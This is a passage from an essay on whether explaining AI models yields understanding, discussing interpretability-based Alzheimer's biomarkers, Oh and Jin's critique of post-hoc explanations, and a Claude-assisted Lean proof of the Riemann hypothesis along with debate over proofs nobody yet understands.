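The word "novel" also needs qualification. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. But *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a review from 2025, describes earlier work that found different fragmentation patterns in the blood of people with Alzheimer's. Goodfire's more modest description, as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first, seems about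 right. Prima Mente could have studied thousands of signals, and looking inside the model led it to prioritize one it hadn't expected.

According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, fragment length may predict Alzheimer's because it tracks the disease or because it correlates with a confounder, and interpretability methods can't distinguish between the two. It reports that experiments to validate the signal are under way and that a publication will follow.

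### Oh and Jin's argument

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a better model and a better explanation could not have settled this, however good both became. They criticize the common practice of training a model on scientific data, explaining it afterwards, and treating the explanation as a discovery about the world.

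Many scientists do this with simpler tools than sparse autoencoders. One of the most popular, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 50 per cent. For a certain patient, it predicts 70 per cent from her fragment lengths alone, 60 per cent from her age alone and 90 per cent from both. Length raises the predicted risk by 20 points if it is added first and by 30 if it is added after age. SHAP credits length with the average, 25 points. Age gets 15 by the same method, and together they account for the whole rise of 40.

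It is easy to read too much into this result. Most models can't make a prediction from length alone, so the program has to fill in the missing age with values from other people, and the result can depend on how it does so. The average also hides that length matters more once the age is known. The 25 points describe the model's prediction, so they would be the same whether short fragments came from the disease or from the way a clinic stored its samples.

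Saliency maps have similar limits. They show where a small change to the input would most affect the output, but not what concept the network has detected there. Schut and colleagues could not easily have used them on AlphaZero, because many of its inputs are yes-or-no facts that can't change by a small amount, such as whether a bishop is on a certain square.

Oh and Jin don't rest their case on these defects. They allow for a perfectly faithful explanation, and they include circuits of the kind that mechanistic interpretability looks for. The argument goes roughly like this:

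1. To find out whether a model is reliable, scientists compare its predictions with what happens in the world.
2. To find out whether an explanation is faithful, they compare it with what the model computes.
3. Two models can make the same predictions by different computations, and perhaps only one of them works in the way the phenomenon does.
4. Both models can be perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation.
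5. So a scientist who knows only that her model is reliable and her explanation faithful doesn't know which kind of model she has.

A scientist who explains her model and concludes that the phenomenon works the same way may be right, but only by luck. Suppose a sealed machine adds by the clock method, and she trains a network to predict its output. If the network learns the pizza method instead, she could explain the network perfectly and still be wrong about the machine.

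The problem is more familiar when a model relies on a proxy, something that is correlated with the thing of interest but isn't part of it. Oh and Jin describe networks that Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained in 2021 to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. These explanations were faithful. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different places, which used different markers. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

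Testing a model in new hospitals can reveal that it relies on a proxy only if the proxy stops working there. Oh and Jin's harder example is the way patients lie or stand for the X-ray. Suppose sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones in every hospital that anyone can test. A model that uses the position will then make the same predictions as one that uses signs of the disease, and testing more patients won't tell the two models apart. A single sick patient in a healthy person's position would be enough, but such patients never turn up by themselves, so someone has to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone alike. Doing either requires already knowing something about the disease or the ward.

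A radiologist would be suspicious of an explanation that mentioned position, because she knows that position isn't a disease. That knowledge comes from outside the model, as the doctors' knowledge of asthma did. Scientists would most like to trust an explanation when a model has found something new, but that is when they are least likely to have such knowledge. Nobody can tell just by looking at "short fragments" whether it is a sign of disease, like a shadow on the lung, or an artifact, like a marker in the corner of the X-ray.

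One reply is to restrict the model in advance so that it has to work the way the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin answer that the knowledge then comes from the restriction. For example, the designers of the graph network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation had supplied it with the laws of motion. The network did find the force law itself, but Oh and Jin would say that this part still needed an outside check, which was easy because physicists already knew the law.

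Their conclusion is limited to what reliability and faithfulness can establish by themselves. Testing a signal in more hospitals can still strengthen the evidence that it reflects a disease. Suppose interpretability finds 100 signals, of which 20 reflect a disease, 60 are proxies that work only in some hospitals, and 20 are proxies that work everywhere. Before any testing, a signal has a 20 per cent chance of reflecting the disease. Testing in enough hospitals eliminates the 60 and raises the chance to 50 per cent. That is a large improvement and makes the testing worthwhile, but more hospitals can't raise the chance further, because the remaining 20 proxies work in all of them.

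Oh and Jin, like Sullivan, accept that an explanation can supply a hypothesis worth investigating, as long as there is some outside reason to take it seriously.

### From a signal to a cause

This argument is weaker against the chess study than against the medical one, because the rules of chess provide the outside check. Anyone can play out AlphaZero's plan against a strong program and see whether it works. They can also change the position, for example by removing the pawn on h6. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and if the queen sacrifice then loses, the pawn is part of the reason the plan works. That would be true even if nobody understood how AlphaZero found the move.

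We can't tell from the rules whether v stands for a single idea. The moves may all be good even if the concept that supposedly unites them is an accident of the search. The study also didn't test whether the grandmasters now win more games. They learned to choose AlphaZero's move more often, which is probably an improvement, but a person who plays the first move of a deep plan and misunderstands the rest could end up worse off than before.

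Alzheimer's has no rulebook to consult, as chess does, and the evidence needed depends on whether the claim is about association or cause. The fragments are debris from dying cells, so shortening them would presumably not give anyone Alzheimer's, just as moving a barometer's needle would not change the air pressure. A blood test only needs the association to hold among the people who will take it, which larger and more varied groups of patients can show. Prima Mente also hopes to find drug targets, which requires knowing what makes the fragments short.

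Several things other than Alzheimer's itself could explain a difference in fragment patterns. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* notes that heart disease, autoimmune disease and other conditions common in old age often involve long-term tissue damage and inflammation, and that fragment patterns may carry information about these too. People with Alzheimer's might have more inflammation for an unrelated reason, or a clinic might have stored their blood for longer.

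Experiments could help distinguish between these explanations. To test the effect of storage, researchers could divide one person's blood into several tubes, leave them for different lengths of time, and see whether the fragments change. To test the effect of the disease, they could produce Alzheimer's-like damage in some cultured brain cells but not others, treat all the cells identically otherwise, and measure the DNA they release. If only the damaged cells released shorter fragments, that would be evidence that the damage shortens the fragments, at least in a dish. Researchers could then test whether a drug that prevents the damage also keeps the fragments at their usual length.

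Researchers could also follow healthy people for some years. If their fragments shortened before they had any symptoms, drugs prescribed after a diagnosis could not have caused the change. Earlier inflammation still could have, so the researchers would have to measure that as well.

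## A proof that is certain but not yet understood

Nobody knows yet whether short DNA fragments in the blood reflect Alzheimer's disease, so one reason to want an explanation is to find out whether the signal is real. Mathematicians sometimes don't have that reason, because a proof has already shown that the result is true. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

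The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, every s that makes the function zero has a real part of ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. These zeros determine how far the primes deviate from their average spacing, so if the hypothesis is true, the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

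The Riemann Hypothesis is now a theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), but nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument. People wanted explanations of the hospital model and AlphaFold partly because they weren't sure how far to trust the predictions. Nobody doubts the Riemann result, which raises the question of what an explanation would add.

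### How a computer checked it

Lean's checker, called the kernel, is a small program that tests each step against a few logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the kernel's literal method with the statistical method of models like Claude. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

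The kernel does not check whether the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians care about. If a file defined the "zeta function" as always equal to 1, the function would have no zeros, and the claim that all its zeros have real part ½ would be trivially true. Alpöge's proof uses the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before anyone had a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. A Hindustan Times article is out of date in reporting that no outsider had confirmed this.

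### Should he have released it?

Alpöge says that he chose the approach and started from a simpler version of the problem that he understood, and that Claude then got ahead of him. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them may make no sense. Claude also wrote the argument out in ordinary mathematical language, but that version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. He has promised to study the proof and write it up properly, and he expects to find that most of it is unnecessary.

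Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He thinks Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. He writes that proof and understanding are now "two quite different things". He compares Alpöge to someone who has found the right book in a library of every possible book, though he later conceded that the comparison gives Alpöge too little credit.

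One of Calegari's readers replied that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups either, yet mathematicians accept it. But many people wrote that proof in pieces, and each understood their own piece. Alpöge's proof had important parts that no person had understood when he released it.

Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of Oxford told the Times. Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March 2026 that people prized such problems partly because a solution seemed to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Calegari says that mathematicians would rightly praise a completely different proof if somebody finished one. Since a second proof would hardly make the theorem more certain, they would have to be praising it for some other reason.

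### Four colours and 10,000 primes

Mathematicians had a similar argument in the 1970s about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without two neighbouring regions matching. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of these. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of almost 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours checking that any map that needs five colours and contains one of these arrangements can be turned into a smaller map that also needs five. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs a fifth colour.

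The proof was controversial. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston wrote that the controversy had little to do with whether the theorem was true. People still wanted to understand a proof as well as know the result. He compared them to beginners with a computer who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise that a list of answers wasn't what they wanted. Sanderson (2026) recounts in *If math is more than proof* that Thurston thought the right question about mathematicians was how they advance human understanding of mathematics.

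Early in his career, Thurston proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians left the field. He thought one reason they left was that his papers did little to teach people the ideas behind the theorems. His experience is a better argument for Conrad's side than any rule that authors must understand what they publish. It is also a reason to explain the proof soon, and Alpöge's release at least lets other people help with that.

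De Toffoli and Duede distinguish two notions of proof in *After Math* (2026), which discusses an earlier AI proof. A logical proof is a valid deduction that a machine can check. An intelligible proof also gives people ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. They conclude that an AI system that provides only a logical proof has given an answer but not a solution. This seems too strong for the Riemann hypothesis. Many mathematicians have proved theorems by assuming the hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption without understanding any of the Lean code.

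### What makes a proof explanatory

Philosophers call a proof explanatory if it shows why a theorem is true, not only that it is true. Marc Lange uses an example from a calculator keypad. Writing the three digits in any row, column or diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321 or 147741. All 16 numbers made this way are divisible by 37. Anyone can prove this by dividing each one, but the result still looks like a coincidence.

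A second proof removes that impression. The digits along any line of the keypad go up or down in equal steps, so they have the form a, a + d, a + 2d. The six-digit number is then

1221 × (91a + 10d)

and 1221 = 33 × 37. This proof also answers questions about numbers that aren't on the keypad. The digits 1, 3 and 5 go up in equal steps, so 135531 must be divisible by 37, and it is. The digits 1, 2 and 4 do not, and 124421 leaves a remainder of 27.

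Mark Steiner, who wrote about such proofs in 1978, would say that the second proof explains the result because it depends on a characteristic property of these numbers, the equal steps, and shows what happens when that property changes. Lange would emphasise that the result is striking because all 16 numbers share a divisor, and that the second proof derives this from something else they share. Others, including Michael Resnik and David Kushner, have doubted that a proof can be explanatory independently of what a particular reader wants to know. The idea that a proof should explain its result goes back to Aristotle, whom the mathematician Andrew Granville quotes as requiring that a demonstration start from things that are "explanatory of the conclusion".

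This kind of explanation is not causal. The equal steps don't make anything happen to 123321, and nobody can change its digits without turning to a different number. The flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, and not the other way around, because the height is a cause of the shadow's length. Mathematicians cannot use causes to distinguish an explanation from a mere deduction, which is partly why philosophers disagree about what the difference is.

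The Riemann hypothesis has a counterpart to 124421. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function with much the same symmetry as the zeta function, but with zeros in places the hypothesis rules out for the zeta function. Any valid proof must therefore use some property that the zeta function has and theirs lacks. The usual candidate is a formula that expresses the zeta function in terms of the primes. Alpöge's proof must use such a property somewhere in its 17 million lines. An explanation would let a reader find where it does and see how the argument fails for Davenport and Heilbronn's function.

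### The ideas in the proof so far

Mathematicians already know the proof's outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. They concern a weighted sum over primes and prime powers up to x, minus its expected size.

1. The first part shows that sums of this kind stay below a ceiling only slightly higher than √x, on long stretches of arbitrarily large numbers.
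2. The second shows that no zero has a real part above ½. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave whose height grows like x^0.6. When x is a trillion, that is about 16 million, leaving out constant factors, while √x is only 1 million. The wave goes up as well as down, so it would eventually break the ceiling.
3. The third uses the zeta function's symmetry. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, and the second part has excluded those.

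The last two parts are well understood, so nearly all the difficulty is in the first. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* traces the approach to Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov counted points by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most 100 points. The method uses derivatives to detect the repeats, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude worked out that the chain needs about √x links, or a million when x is a trillion.

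Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the proof does not answer the question "why?" at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. That is a little harsh given this outline, which still doesn't explain why such a long chain keeps the sum below the ceiling. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page draft guide that the number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) wrote with several AI systems. The draft of 22 November reduces the main estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but proves none of them outright.

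On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of the Lean proof that is about 76,000 lines long, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein confirmed the next day that it passes the same kinds of checks.

It is too early to say whether the proof contains the new mathematics that Tao expected. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined different fields, the highest figures of the five. This is consistent with a new connection between distant areas. But Zador's program sorted the steps largely by the names of files and results. Mathlib is also the only library the proof builds on directly, so the proof has to include proofs of any other published theorems it uses,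 and some of its breadth probably comes from those.

Experts have understood other machine proofs quickly. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance away from the line with real part 1. The proof came with a 199-page explanation, also written by AI, and within two weeks Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the October proof mostly combined things people had already toyed with, but that the new proof seems to have completely different ingredients.

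Tao has called this work "digestion" since the summer, when he wrote posts digesting a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial equations can be reversed, and constructions for a problem about distances between points. The use of digestion is especially clear with a counterexample, because anyone can check one by calculation without knowing where it came from. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed three new results by how well people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last. OpenAI's write-ups of its results can be hard to follow, and Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) have invited mathematicians to improve them in *oai-math-revised*.

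Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, wants universities to give credit for work that produces what he calls motivated explanations, which introduce each new idea only after the reader has met the problem it solves. An explanatory proof may not meet this standard. The formula with 1221, for example, shows why the keypad numbers are divisible by 37, but a student may still wonder how anybody thought of it. Sanderson accepts that no program will ever check motivated explanations the way Lean checks proofs.

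### How far the comparison with prediction goes

Zador suggests that a proof nobody can follow may be the mathematical version of a prediction without understanding. He thinks people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. Size clearly matters, but it can't be the only factor, because Sernau's team also posted an edition of the proof meant for reading, which is four times as long as the compact one, at about 300,000 lines.

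Before November, mathematicians had something like a prediction, because computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros and all of them had a real part of ½. But such patterns can fail. For example, a standard formula for the number of primes below x gives too high an answer for every x anyone has tried. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must sometimes give too low an answer, and the first time is probably near 10³¹⁶, too far for a computer to reach by counting. The pattern in the zeros could have failed too. The theorem covers every zero, so none is out of distribution, and nobody needs an explanation to know where the theorem holds.

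That removes most of the practical benefits claimed for explanation, at least for someone who only wants to use the theorem. People might still want an explanation because they hope it will lead to new ideas, or because they want to understand for its own sake. New ideas could matter a great deal, because number theorists have similar conjectures about many other functions the theorem doesn't cover. They can't work out how to prove those just from knowing that the hypothesis is true for the zeta function, but they might if they knew which properties the proof depends on.

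Explaining a proof is also safer than explaining a predictive model. As Oh and Jin argued, a scientist can explain a reliable model perfectly and still be wrong about the world, because the model may rely on a proxy. A valid proof can't have that fault, because its premises imply the theorem. Someone who works through the Lean code will learn a valid way to prove the theorem, but if Alpöge is right that most of the code is unnecessary, they may spend months on steps the theorem doesn't need.
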